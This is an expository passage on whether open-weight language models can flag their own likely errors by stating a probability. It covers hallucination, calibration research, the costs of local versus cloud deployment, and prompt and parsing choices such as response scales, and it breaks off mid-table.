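# Asking open-weight language models for the probability that their answers are wrong: hallucination detection and calibration

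## Hallucinations, open-weight models and stated probabilities

A large language model produces text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and that text can be fluent but wrong. One simple way to catch wrong answers is to ask the model, right after it has answered, for the probability that the answer is incorrect. The model replies with a number, such as 0.2. The request adds only a few tokens and does not require access to the model's internals, so software can easily use the number to pick out answers that a person should check. How reliable the number is varies from model to model and has to be measured.

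Much of the practical interest concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Well-known examples include the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Organisations that cannot send their data to a cloud service, or do not want to pay for one, run these models on their own machines.

### False answers and unsupported answers

A hallucination is a fluent response that is factually wrong or that the supplied material does not support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe hallucinations as "plausible falsehoods". They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each reply had the requested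 format, and its wording gave no sign that it was wrong.

"Hallucination" covers two kinds of error that need different checks. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) distinguishes open-domain hallucination, where a model answers from what it learned in training and gets the facts wrong, from closed-domain hallucination, where it summarises or translates a source document and adds something the document doesn't contain. If a summary of a lease gives the rent as €900 but the lease doesn't state the rent, that is a closed-domain hallucination even if the tenant does pay €900. Anyone with the lease can find the mistake. There is often nothing to check an open-domain answer against, so a warning from the model would be most useful there. The distinction also matters when asking a model how likely its answer is to be wrong, because "wrong" could mean factually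 false or unsupported by the source unless the prompt specifies which.

A long answer may contain one false sentence among twenty true ones. Researchers sometimes label individual sentences or facts, but they most often judge the response as a whole. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, takes this approach. A grading model marks each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and the analysis excludes abstentions, so an answer of "I don't know" doesn't count for or against a detector.

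Even very strong models answer when they should abstain. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. Jackson, Keating and colleagues designed the test and describe it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). They give the model no documents or search tools and instruct it to answer only if it is confident. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not fully correct, including partly correct answers and refusals, rather than among all responses. A model with a rate of 59% that got 60 of 100 questions right would give about 24 wrong answers and decline or be partly right on the other 16.

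The hallucination rate measures how readily a model guesses, which is only loosely tied to how much it knows. A model that declined every question would score zero. When the test appeared in 2025, GPT-5 at high effort had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a rate of 26%. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium effort.

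Kalai and colleagues trace the guessing to two stages of training. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Spelling follows rules that the model can learn from this text, but birthdays don't, so the model has little evidence for a birthday that the text mentions once or never. Kalai and colleagues extend the earlier result by Kalai and Vempala to give a lower bound on hallucinations. If a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should be expected to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday facts. The bound applies to arbitrary facts like these and gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, where a rule determines the answer.

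Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could in principle teach the model to decline. Most benchmarks discourage this because they award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with chance p of being right scores p points on average and declining scores zero, so guessing is better however small p is. The main index of AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a guess scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only if p exceeds one half. Answering only above that threshold, or a higher one, requires an estimate of p for each answer.

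### Token probabilities and stated probabilities

At each step of writing, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens that really came next in the training text receive high probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. This product shrinks as the answer grows, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that this allows outputs of different lengths to be compared.

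The token probability of an answer differs from a probability that the model writes down. In an example from *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), OpenAI's GPT-3 is asked for 952 − 55 and correctly answers 897. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model writes 897 as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The token probability of the answer is then 0.72, or about 0.85 after the correction for length. Neither figure appears in the text, so a program has to calculate them from the model's output distribution.

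The model writes its stated probability as text after the answer, for example "Confidence: 61%". The tokens in that line have probabilities of their own. The model might assign 0.3 to writing "61" and 0.2 to writing "70", but if it writes "61", the stated probability is still 61%. If the model assigned a probability of 0.72 to its answer, the generation procedure doesn't copy that number into the text or force the stated probability to match it.

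A probability that the model writes out can be useful even when one can be computed from its tokens, because a token probability applies to only one wording of an answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are the same answer to a question but split the probability between them. The problem is worse when a question has several right answers. If the task is to name any prime number below 208, the correct answers share the probability, and each can get a low one even though the model would almost never be wrong.

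Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), which avoids the problem without asking the model for a number. The prompt contains the question, the proposed answer, and a request to classify the answer as true or false. A program then reads the probability the model assigns to the option "True". This is still a token probability, but a single token represents the whole claim, regardless of the answer's wording.

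Most studies ask for confidence, meaning the probability that the answer is right. If c is the stated confidence and q is the stated probability of error, then q = 1 − c, and the 61% in the subtraction becomes q = 0.39. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines uncertainty in the same way for its comparison of 80 models. However, a model asked directly for q might well give a number other than 0.39.

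Calibration and discrimination determine what stated probabilities can be used for. The probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the responses with q = 0.2 are wrong. They discriminate well if wrong responses tend to receive a higher q than right ones. A model can have either property without the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence is no help in choosing which answers to check.

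### Three levels of access

Which warning signals an organisation can use depends on what it can get out of the model, and Li and colleagues sort detection methods accordingly:

- **Output text only (black-box).** The stated probability belongs here. So does sampling consistency, which means generating several answers to one question and measuring how much they disagree.
- **Token probabilities as well (gray-box).** These allow scores based on the probability of the answer, and they allow P(True).
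- **Internal activations as well (white-box).** Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes between input and output. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to predict errors from them.

A company that sells access to a model over the internet decides what its customers can see. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-6 Astra private, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, so outsiders cannot inspect its activations, and they get token probabilities only if the company returns them. Someone who has downloaded a model can see its text, token probabilities and activations.

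A stated probability may be one of the few signals available from a closed model, but an open model also provides richer ones. The case for using it on an open model therefore rests on its being simple and taking little compute. It adds one line of output and requires no repeated sampling or classifier training.

### From a fine-tuned GPT-3 to simply asking

Lin and colleagues believed they were the first to show a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic examples, mostly addition and subtraction. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label. The label was GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of question, so it could be far too low for an unusually easy question of a hard type. They then tested the model on other kinds of problem and scored its confidence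 with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (here multiplied by 100; lower is better).

The results were mixed. On questions with several correct answers, the stated numbers scored 22.0, against 37.4 for the token probability of the answer and 33.7 for a "True" token trained for the purpose. On multiplication and division the order reversed, with 15.5 for the stated numbers, 10.4 for the token probability and 11.7 for the "True" token. A constant guess would have scored 15.3. Putting 50 labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning worked nearly as well. The researchers took this as a sign that the pretrained model already had some usable information about its own errors.

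Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied P(True) in models of up to 52 billion parameters. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. With 20 examples, its calibration became reasonable, and answers with P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than answers in general. The examples improved calibration more than discrimination. The group also tried training a model to write the probability, as a percentage, that it could answer a given question. Early experiments showed no major gains, and the group switched to a numerical output attached to the network.

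Nearly all of those experiments used models that had only been pretrained. By 2023 the popular models were chat assistants trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses people prefer. There were signs that this training damaged the calibration of token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked chat models, with no extra training, to state the probability that their answers were correct. This often cut the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by about half. For ChatGPT on trivia questions the error fell from 0.140 to 0.068, and to 0.050 when the prompt asked for two guesses with a probability for each.

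The study tested only one open model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, and its gains were less consistent, which limits what the results show about open models. On the trivia questions, its calibration error fell from 0.151 to 0.071, but a measure of how accuracy improves as one discards the least confident answers worsened from 0.865 to 0.793. That measure also got worse on science questions and improved only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Some of the loss may come from the answers themselves, since the comparison method returned the most common of ten sampled answers.

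Many of the closed models did not reveal their token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated the probability of an answer from how often it appeared in those ten samples. The written number therefore beat a coarse estimate. Someone running an open model can read the exact token probabilities, which could be harder to beat.

Developers seldom publish calibration figures for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration, so people who download the open-weight models have to measure it themselves.

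## Why organisations run open models on their own hardware

*From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026), a study of software for serving models locally, cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that on-premise infrastructure (hardware that organisations run themselves) accounted for 15.9% of global spending on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025. Whether an organisation runs models locally for privacy or to save money affects which error checks it can use. A firm that only wants to save money can still send its hardest questions to a stronger cloud model, but a hospital that has decided not to share patient records can't.

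### What an API call sends out

When a program calls a cloud model through an API (application programming interface), it has to send everything the model needs to answer, which is usually much more than the question. If someone asks about a contract, the software pastes the relevant passages into the prompt. In a longer session it often resends the earlier exchanges as well, because the model doesn't retain them between calls. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, recorded the traffic of one developer at the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Pegatron, who used Anthropic's Claude models as coding agents for 28 days. The average request contained about 480,000 tokens. Using a cloud agent this way means sending source code, database schemas and logs to the provider.

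A company may want to keep even its searches confidential. *Porting an LLM based Application from ChatGPT to an On-Premise Environment* (Paloniemi, Setälä and Mikkonen, 2025) describes a company that wanted an AI assistant to find public tenders without other companies discovering which ones interested it.

Data-protection law usually allows organisations to use cloud models, but it attaches conditions. Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that gives personal data to a provider needs a contract requiring the provider to follow the organisation's documented instructions. Chapter V sets further conditions if the data leaves the European Economic Area. Article 9 prohibits processing health data and other sensitive data unless an exception applies. In the United States, the HIPAA Privacy Rule allows a hospital to send identifiable patient information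 to a cloud provider only after the provider signs a "business associate agreement" that limits what it may do with the information. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks' contracts with technology suppliers to specify where the suppliers process data, and banks remain fully responsible for their own compliance.

The rules are stricter for government secrets. Paloniemi and colleagues give the example of Katakri, Finland's set of security audit criteria, which requires highly classified information to stay within controlled spaces.

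Many organisations that cite privacy could therefore lawfully use some cloud services. They would have to negotiate the contract, check where the data goes and how long the provider keeps it, and trust the provider to comply. Running the model locally avoids sending data to a provider, although the data still needs protection inside the organisation. At Pegatron, prompts from several departments pass through the same GPUs and server logs, so Peng and colleagues describe access controls and network barriers that separate the departments.

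### When local hardware pays for itself

Buying hardware replaces a charge per token with a largely fixed cost, so the more an organisation uses a model, the better local hardware compares. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, calculate how long an Nvidia RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card (GPU) with a list price of $2,000, takes to pay for itself:

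days to break even = hardware cost ÷ (tokens per day × saving per token)

Their cloud alternative is GPT-5 nano, a budget model from OpenAI that cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens in January 2026. Electricity for a small local model costs about $0.002 per million tokens, so running locally saves about $0.228. An organisation that processes 30 million tokens a day saves $6.84 a day and breaks even after 292 days. At one million tokens a day, breaking even would take 8,772 days, or 24 years.

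This calculation leaves out staff. Peng and colleagues put the cost of employing an engineer to maintain such systems in Taiwan at $3,125 a month. Suppose the card takes up a quarter of that engineer's time, or about $26 a day. The results then look like this:

| Tokens per day | Saving per day before staff costs | Break-even without staff | Break-even with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $0.23 | 24 years | never |
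| 30 million | $6.84 | 292 days | never |
| 300 million | $68.40 | 29 days | 47 days |

The highest volume is within the speed Knoop and Holtmann measured for short prompts. At 30 million tokens a day, the card saves about $205 a month, which pays for less than a day and a half of the engineer's time. Wages are higher in much of Europe and the United States, so the savings would pay for even less time there.

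The payback time depends as much on the choice of cloud model as on the volume. Against Claude Opus 4.5, at an average of $15 per million tokens, the same card pays for itself in four days. However, the card runs Qwen3-8B, which is much weaker than Opus, and an organisation satisfied with Qwen3-8B would probably not have paid for Opus.

A hospital example in *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* has the same problem. The hospital sends 648,000 requests a day, which would cost about $900,000 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4o prices. A server that can handle them costs $150,000. At GPT-5 nano's prices, the same tokens would cost about $30,000 a year. If the cheaper model could do the work, the server would take five years to pay for itself, even excluding the cost of power and staff.

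The cloud also tends to be cheaper when use is light or irregular, because an idle GPU costs nearly as much as a busy one. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU that rented for $6.98 an hour. A million output tokens cost $0.31 when the GPU was fully loaded and $7.60 when it received one request per second. Many organisations would send fewer requests than that. If 200 employees each ask 20 questions over an eight-hour day, the GPU receives one request about every seven seconds, and a million output tokens cost about $55 by the same arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $15 per million output tokens, plus a smaller charge for input.

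*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a GPU that runs continuously. The GPU breaks even at 3.7 billion tokens a month against an API that charges $0.60 per million tokens, and at 14.9 billion against one that charges $0.15. The single GPU in the study could process far less than either volume. These figures imply a GPU bill of about $2,200 a month, whereas Knoop and Holtmann's consumer card costs $2,000 once, which explains much of the difference between the two studies.

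The Pegatron comparison includes hardware, power and staff, and it found that the local system was cheaper than Claude if other people shared the GPUs, but more expensive if they didn't. After the 28 days with Claude, the developer spent another 28 days with GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, open models from the Chinese company Zhipu, on four of Pegatron's own GPUs. The Claude bill was $8,785. It would have been $77,059 without prompt caching, a discount for text that the provider has already processed. For the local system, Peng and colleagues charged $16 an hour for the GPUs and $893 for power, staff and premises. They also priced the time spent fixing faulty code in both periods, which brought the Claude total to $9,774. The local total was $5,859, or 40% less, if other people used the GPUs for the rest of the month and the developer paid for only 160 hours. It was $14,051, or 44% more than Claude,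 if the developer had to pay for the GPUs around the clock.

These totals are rough, since they come from one developer, who used about 17 times as many tokens in the Claude period. The comparison also uses Anthropic's list prices, and a discount of about 45% on the API bill would have removed the saving.

### Moving a procurement assistant off ChatGPT

Paloniemi and colleagues moved a tender-search system called AIPA (Artificial Intelligence Procurement Assistant) to local hardware. AIPA matches company profiles with public calls for bids. The original version used ChatGPT to translate text, extract search terms from a profile and suggest similar words, and then searched a database of tenders. The customer wanted a local version because of secrecy, the option of customising the system, and the cost of ChatGPT.

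Moving from ChatGPT to local models was fairly simple. The developers put all calls to ChatGPT behind a single function, so they could replace the model without rewriting the rest of the program. They chose consumer GPUs because the system was for individuals and small teams. They selected one small and one large open model, either made in the EU or trained on openly published data, and served them with llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. The local interface used the same format as the cloud one.

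Hallucination caused the biggest problems. The small model gave outdated or incorrect information about procurement, and the developers concluded that its training data lacked recent material on the subject. They had a language model write questions and answers based on documents in the tender database, then fine-tuned the small model on these pairs with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The results became more relevant. The developers did not have the resources to fine-tune the large model.

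The customer adopted the local system mainly because of cost, although Paloniemi and colleagues say it was less powerful than the original. They relied on users' impressions instead of a benchmark and did not count errors before or after the move, so the case doesn't show that moving to a local model increased hallucination.

AIPA's design also limited the harm that a hallucination could do. The model only helped to search the database, and everything the user saw came from the database. An invented search term might cause AIPA to miss a tender, but the user would not read a made-up deadline. Many other applications show the model's text directly to the user, so they need warnings about individual answers more.

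### Smaller models than the open-weight leaders

The best open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared them on an Artificial Analysis index that puts older and newer models on one scale. For each open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score and counted the days since then. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

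The research group Epoch AI finds a similar gap on its own index. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, which is about the difference in score between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both measures combine results from many tests, so the gap in factual reliability could be larger or smaller.

Few organisations can run the leading open-weight models on their own machines, because the parameters have to fit in GPU memory. A billion parameters take up 2 GB at 16 bits each. Quantisation, which stores the parameters at lower numerical precision, can reduce this to just over 0.5 GB. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and would need about 1,500 GB at 16 bits. Pegatron used a version with roughly 4 bits per parameter, which still took up 465 GB and needed four data-centre GPUs. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) estimates that an eight-GPU server costs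 about $1 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance, and warns that cloud APIs may remain the better choice if the server would often be idle.

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, list the hardware that open models of different sizes need at 8 bits per parameter. Together with Knoop and Holtmann's tests at 4 bits, their list gives a sense of what various budgets allow:

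| GPUs | GPU cost | Example of a model that fits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5060 Ti (16 GB) | $500 | Qwen3-8B, 4-bit | Knoop and Holtmann |
| One RTX 5090 (32 GB) | $2,000 | Gemma 3 27B, 4-bit | Knoop and Holtmann |
| One A100 (80 GB) | $15,000 | Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit | Pan and colleagues |
| Two A100s | $30,000 | GLM-4.5-Air (106B), 8-bit | Pan and colleagues |
| Sixteen A100s | $240,000 | Kimi K2 (1,000B), 8-bit | Pan and colleagues |

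The text a model is processing also takes up memory. Gemma 3 12B ran on a single 16 GB card with short prompts, but it ran out of memory when Knoop and Holtmann gave it documents of 8,000 tokens. Quantisation reduces accuracy. Storing Gemma 3 12B in a 4-bit format lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 62% to 58%, and Qwen3-8B fell from 77% to 75%.

A small model can be adequate for a narrow task. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) is about software that extracts findings from radiology reports. It estimates the cost of local use by assuming that a single GPU processes 4,500 reports an hour, a rate based on speed tests of Gemma 3 12B quantised to 4 bits.

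On more demanding work, a modest gap on benchmarks can come with a much larger gap in practice. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' main index in July 2026, against 56 for Claude Opus 4.8. At Pegatron, 75% of the code changes a developer saved while using GLM were fixes, compared with 46% while using Claude. In the GLM period, 29 fixes corrected misused interfaces or software packages, including references to modules that did not exist, compared with three in the Claude period. The model, its precision and the coding software all changed at once, so Peng and colleagues could not tell how much each contributed. The developer was also the first author and knew what the study was testing.

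### Which error checks remain possible

An organisation that runs models locally for privacy can't use a stronger cloud model to check the local model's answers for hallucinations, because the cloud model would need the question, the answer and often the source documents, which are the data the organisation wants to protect. A second local model could check the answers instead, but the two models would have to share the available memory, and a checker that fits may be no stronger than the model it checks.

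Organisations that stay local only to save money could also send some of their work to a hosted model. Peng and colleagues simulated a system that sent the largest code changes, 28% of the total, to Claude and left the rest to the local model. It cost 26% less than using Claude for everything, while using only the local model cost 35% less. The share of fixes was 65%, compared with 49% for Claude alone and 73% for the local model alone. Instead of choosing by size, a system could use stated probabilities of error and send Claude the answers that the local model rates as most likely to be wrong, provided that wrong answers do tend to get higher probabilities.

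Sampling consistency keeps the data local, but the model must answer every question several times. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) rule out generating 20 answers per question for models that run on a phone or laptop with about 16 GB of memory, and they used five in their tests.

This budget is tighter when the hardware is busier. On Patil's H100, going from one request per second to ten raised the median wait for the first token only from 38 to 49 milliseconds. A server with that much spare capacity could generate several extra answers with little added delay. A cheap card handling long documents has much less spare capacity. With eight simultaneous requests of 8,000 tokens each, the RTX 5060 Ti in Knoop and Holtmann's tests took almost ten seconds to produce the first token.

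Asking a model for the probability that its answer is wrong takes little extra computation, even when the documents are long. The serving software can cache its intermediate results for text it has already processed, so the model doesn't have to process the documents again. In Pegatron's local system, 86% of the prompt tokens came from such a cache.

The richer signals from a downloaded model need little extra computation. Mittal and Mittal list token-probability scores and probes as needing only a single run of the model, whereas most of the consistency methods they list need a second model to compare the sampled answers. The serving software may need changes before it returns the activations that probes read.

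A cloud provider may stop returning token probabilities when it replaces a model, which would break any detector that relies on them. An organisation that runs a downloaded model decides when to change the model's version or numerical precision, so it can retest its detector before the change takes effect.

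## How the probability is requested and read

A program gets a stated probability in four steps. It has the model answer a question, asks the model for a number, finds the number in the reply, and converts it to a probability of error. The request can take several forms, paraphrased here:

| Variant | Prompt |
|---|---|
| One reply | Answer the question, then give the probability from 0 to 1 that your answer is right. |
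| Second query | Here are a question and a proposed answer. Reply only with your confidence, from 0 to 1, that the answer is right. |
| Probability of error | Here are a question and a proposed answer. Reply only with the probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer is wrong. |
| Words | Answer the question, then choose a phrase for how likely you are to be right, from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". |
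| Reasoning first | Think step by step, then answer. (In a second message:) How likely is your answer to be right? |
| Several guesses | Give your four best guesses and the probability that each is right. |

A model can give different probabilities for the same answer depending on the prompt, so test results for one prompt may not apply to another.

### One reply or two

Asking for the answer and the probability together takes only one call to the model. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, did this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model wrote a short answer after the label "Guess:" and a number after the label "Probability:".

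A model's stated probability is available only if the original prompt asked for it. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, tested 12 open models with four styles of prompt, only one of which asked for a probability. They counted how often each method of estimating confidence came out best. In one tally, stated probabilities came out best in 9 comparisons and token probabilities in 107. Stated probabilities had fewer chances because only one prompt style produced them, but even four times as many wins would have left them well behind.

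A second query works with any response, including a long summary or a piece of code, and it leaves the original prompt unchanged. An organisation can therefore add it to an existing application.

Tian and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-3.5. The one-reply method had a lower calibration error on all three sets of questions: 0.068 against 0.131 on trivia, 0.234 against 0.340 on science, and 0.389 against 0.431 on TruthfulQA. When the prompt asked for two guesses instead of one, the difference on trivia almost disappeared (0.050 against 0.047). GPT-3.5 is a closed model from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current open models.

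On long documents, the second query takes little compute only if the server can reuse its cached results. It can normally reuse them up to the first token that differs from the earlier prompt. If the second query opens with a new system message (the instructions that come before the user's text), the model has to process all the documents again. Keeping the original system message and documents at the start and adding the rating request after them avoids this.

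### From text to an error score

Li and colleagues include a simple detector of this kind in their benchmark, OpenHalDet. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question as usual.
2. The program sends the same model a new prompt with the original task and the "proposed answer". The system message tells the model to act as a strict evaluator and to reply with nothing but a number between 0.0 and 1.0. Random sampling is off.
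3. A parser looks for a number that accompanies a word such as "confidence", "score" or "certainty". If it finds none, it takes the last isolated number in the reply. It accepts decimals, percentages and scales of 1–10 or 1–100.
4. The program clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, which gives the confidence c.
5. If the parser finds no usable number, the program sets c to 0.5.
6. The error score is 1 − c.

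A reply of "Confidence: 85%" gives c = 0.85 and an error score of 0.15, but a bare "1" could mean complete certainty or one out of ten. If the model wrote "0.3, because the treaty dates from 1648", the rule of taking the last number would select 1648, and clipping would then record a confidence of 1 instead of 0.3.

The default of 0.5 is a high error score for a model that usually states a confidence of 0.9 or more, so it puts unreadable replies near the top of the list of suspected errors. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and states a confidence of 0.95 every time, but the parser fails on ten replies. AUROC, a common measure of a detector, is the chance that a random wrong response gets a higher error score than a random right one, with ties counting as half. It should be 0.5 here, because the model states the same confidence for right and wrong answers. Scoring the unreadable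 replies at 0.5 raises it to 0.75 if all ten answers are wrong and lowers it to 0.44 if all ten are right.

Unreadable replies are often concentrated in certain kinds of answer. Kim and Kang's lowest share of readable replies was 89.8%, for Ministral-3-8B on TruthfulQA. The model often wrote long answers and reached the 32-token limit before giving the probability. They dropped such replies from the analysis, which avoids made-up scores but also removes many of the long answers from the test.

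Their parser also had a fallback. If it couldn't find the label "Probability:", it took the first standalone number between 0 and 1. The fallback produced 331 of the 19,604 scores, and excluding them barely changed the main result. Other studies could easily run the same check.

Li and colleagues are stricter with another detector in the same benchmark, which asks the model whether its answer is correct or incorrect. If the software finds neither a token probability nor a readable verdict, it stops with an error instead of assigning a default. A working application could put unreadable replies in a separate category and repeat the query or send them to a person.

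An organisation that runs its own model can prevent most of these failures. Programs such as llama.cpp can restrict which tokens the model may write so that the reply must be a number in the requested range, though that number may still be a poor estimate.

### Asking whether the answer is right or wrong

The program should subtract the model's number from 1 only if the prompt asked for the probability that the answer is right. Confusing this prompt with one that asks for the probability that the answer is wrong reverses the ranking, so the most doubtful answers look the safest.

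The probabilities for "right" and "wrong" should sum to 1, but nothing in the procedure ensures this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a related test, in which six open models separately rated each of the four options in MMLU questions. Only one option is right, so the four ratings should add up to 100%. When each option was presented as the model's own answer, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the format of the ratings. A model that gives a 90% chance that an answer is right may therefore not give a 10% chance that the same answer is wrong.

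Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, reversed the labels at the two ends of the confidence scale for GPT-5.2, a closed model. Its scores then separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well. GPT-5.2 seems to have adapted to the new labels, because giving the same scores as before would have reversed the ranking. A small open model might not adapt as well.

An organisation can test its own model by asking it how likely each of a few hundred answers is to be right, and separately how likely each is to be wrong. Suppose the model gives 0.9 for "right" and 0.3 for "wrong". These sum to 1.2 and imply error probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. The organisation has to check the answers to find out whether 0.1, 0.3 or the average of 0.2 tends to be closest to the real error rate.

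### The response scale

Dai and Wang also asked seven models, five of them open, for whole numbers on scales of different lengths. The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The researchers measured "metacognitive efficiency", or how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones after an adjustment for the difficulty of the task. Higher is better. The open models had these results:

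| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The 0–20 scale was best for all seven models. It also gave a slightly lower calibration error than 0–100 for all six models with published figures; for Qwen3-30B, the error fell from 0.17 to 0.15. The efficiency measure counts a confidence as high if it is above a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95, so part of the gain may depend on whether the numbers a model gives most often fall above or below the cut-off. The 0–20 scale is worth trying, but it needs to be tested on each new model.

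Unusual scales did worse. When Dai and Wang changed the scale from 0 to 100 to 60 to 100, efficiency dropped for all six models they tested this way. The models kept writing numbers near the top instead of spreading their answers over the new range. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's replies were well outside the permitted range.

The prompt should also ask for a whole number. In a pilot without this instruction, about 8% of the replies contained fractions or ranges such as "85–90".

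### Why the numbers cluster, and what ties do

The six main models in Dai and Wang's study used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. The Llama 4 models most often wrote 90, Qwen3-235B wrote 95 about half the time, and Qwen3-30B wrote 100 in 56% of its replies.

Models probably favour round numbers because they generate a confidence number in the same way as any other text. Round numbers are common in written percentages, so a model may give them a high probability whatever answer it is rating. Dai and Wang favour this explanation. They read the probabilities that two open models assigned to the number tokens on MMLU. On the 0–100 scale, 92% of the probability for Llama 4 Maverick and 94% for Qwen3-235B was on multiples of five. On the 0–20 scale, the figures were 67% and 70%, even though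 multiples of five make up slightly more of that scale (5 of 21 values, against 21 of 101). The preference is therefore in the models' probabilities and doesn't come only from always picking the most likely token. Dai and Wang did not count the numbers in the training text, so their results don't establish where the preference comes from.

Clustering of the stated probabilities makes it hard to set a threshold that selects a given number of answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and states a confidence of 100% for 550 answers, 95% for 250, 90% for 100 and less for the remaining 100. Staff have time to check 300 answers. Selecting answers with an error probability of at least 0.10 yields 200, and lowering the threshold to 0.05 yields 450, so no threshold yields 300. Staff could check the 200 and pick another 100 at random from the 250 tied at 0.05, but the stated probabilities don't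 show which of those are more likely to be wrong.

Some wrong answers also can't be caught by any useful threshold. On MMLU, Qwen3-30B got 28% of the questions wrong. It stated a confidence of 100 for 53% of its answers, and a quarter of those were wrong. So out of every 100 questions, about 13 of its 28 wrong answers had a stated error probability of zero. A threshold can catch these 13 only by flagging every answer.

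### Words, reasoning and several guesses

Tian and colleagues tried several of these variants on Llama-2-70B-Chat. In the version with words, the model chose a phrase such as "likely", and the program converted the phrase to a probability. The researchers used two conversions: one from a survey of what people take the phrases to mean, and one from the model's accuracy on separate questions where it had used each phrase. The table gives the calibration errors (lower is better):

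| Variant | Trivia | Science | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, one guess | 0.071 | 0.196 | 0.386 |
| Number, two guesses | 0.060 | 0.153 | 0.340 |
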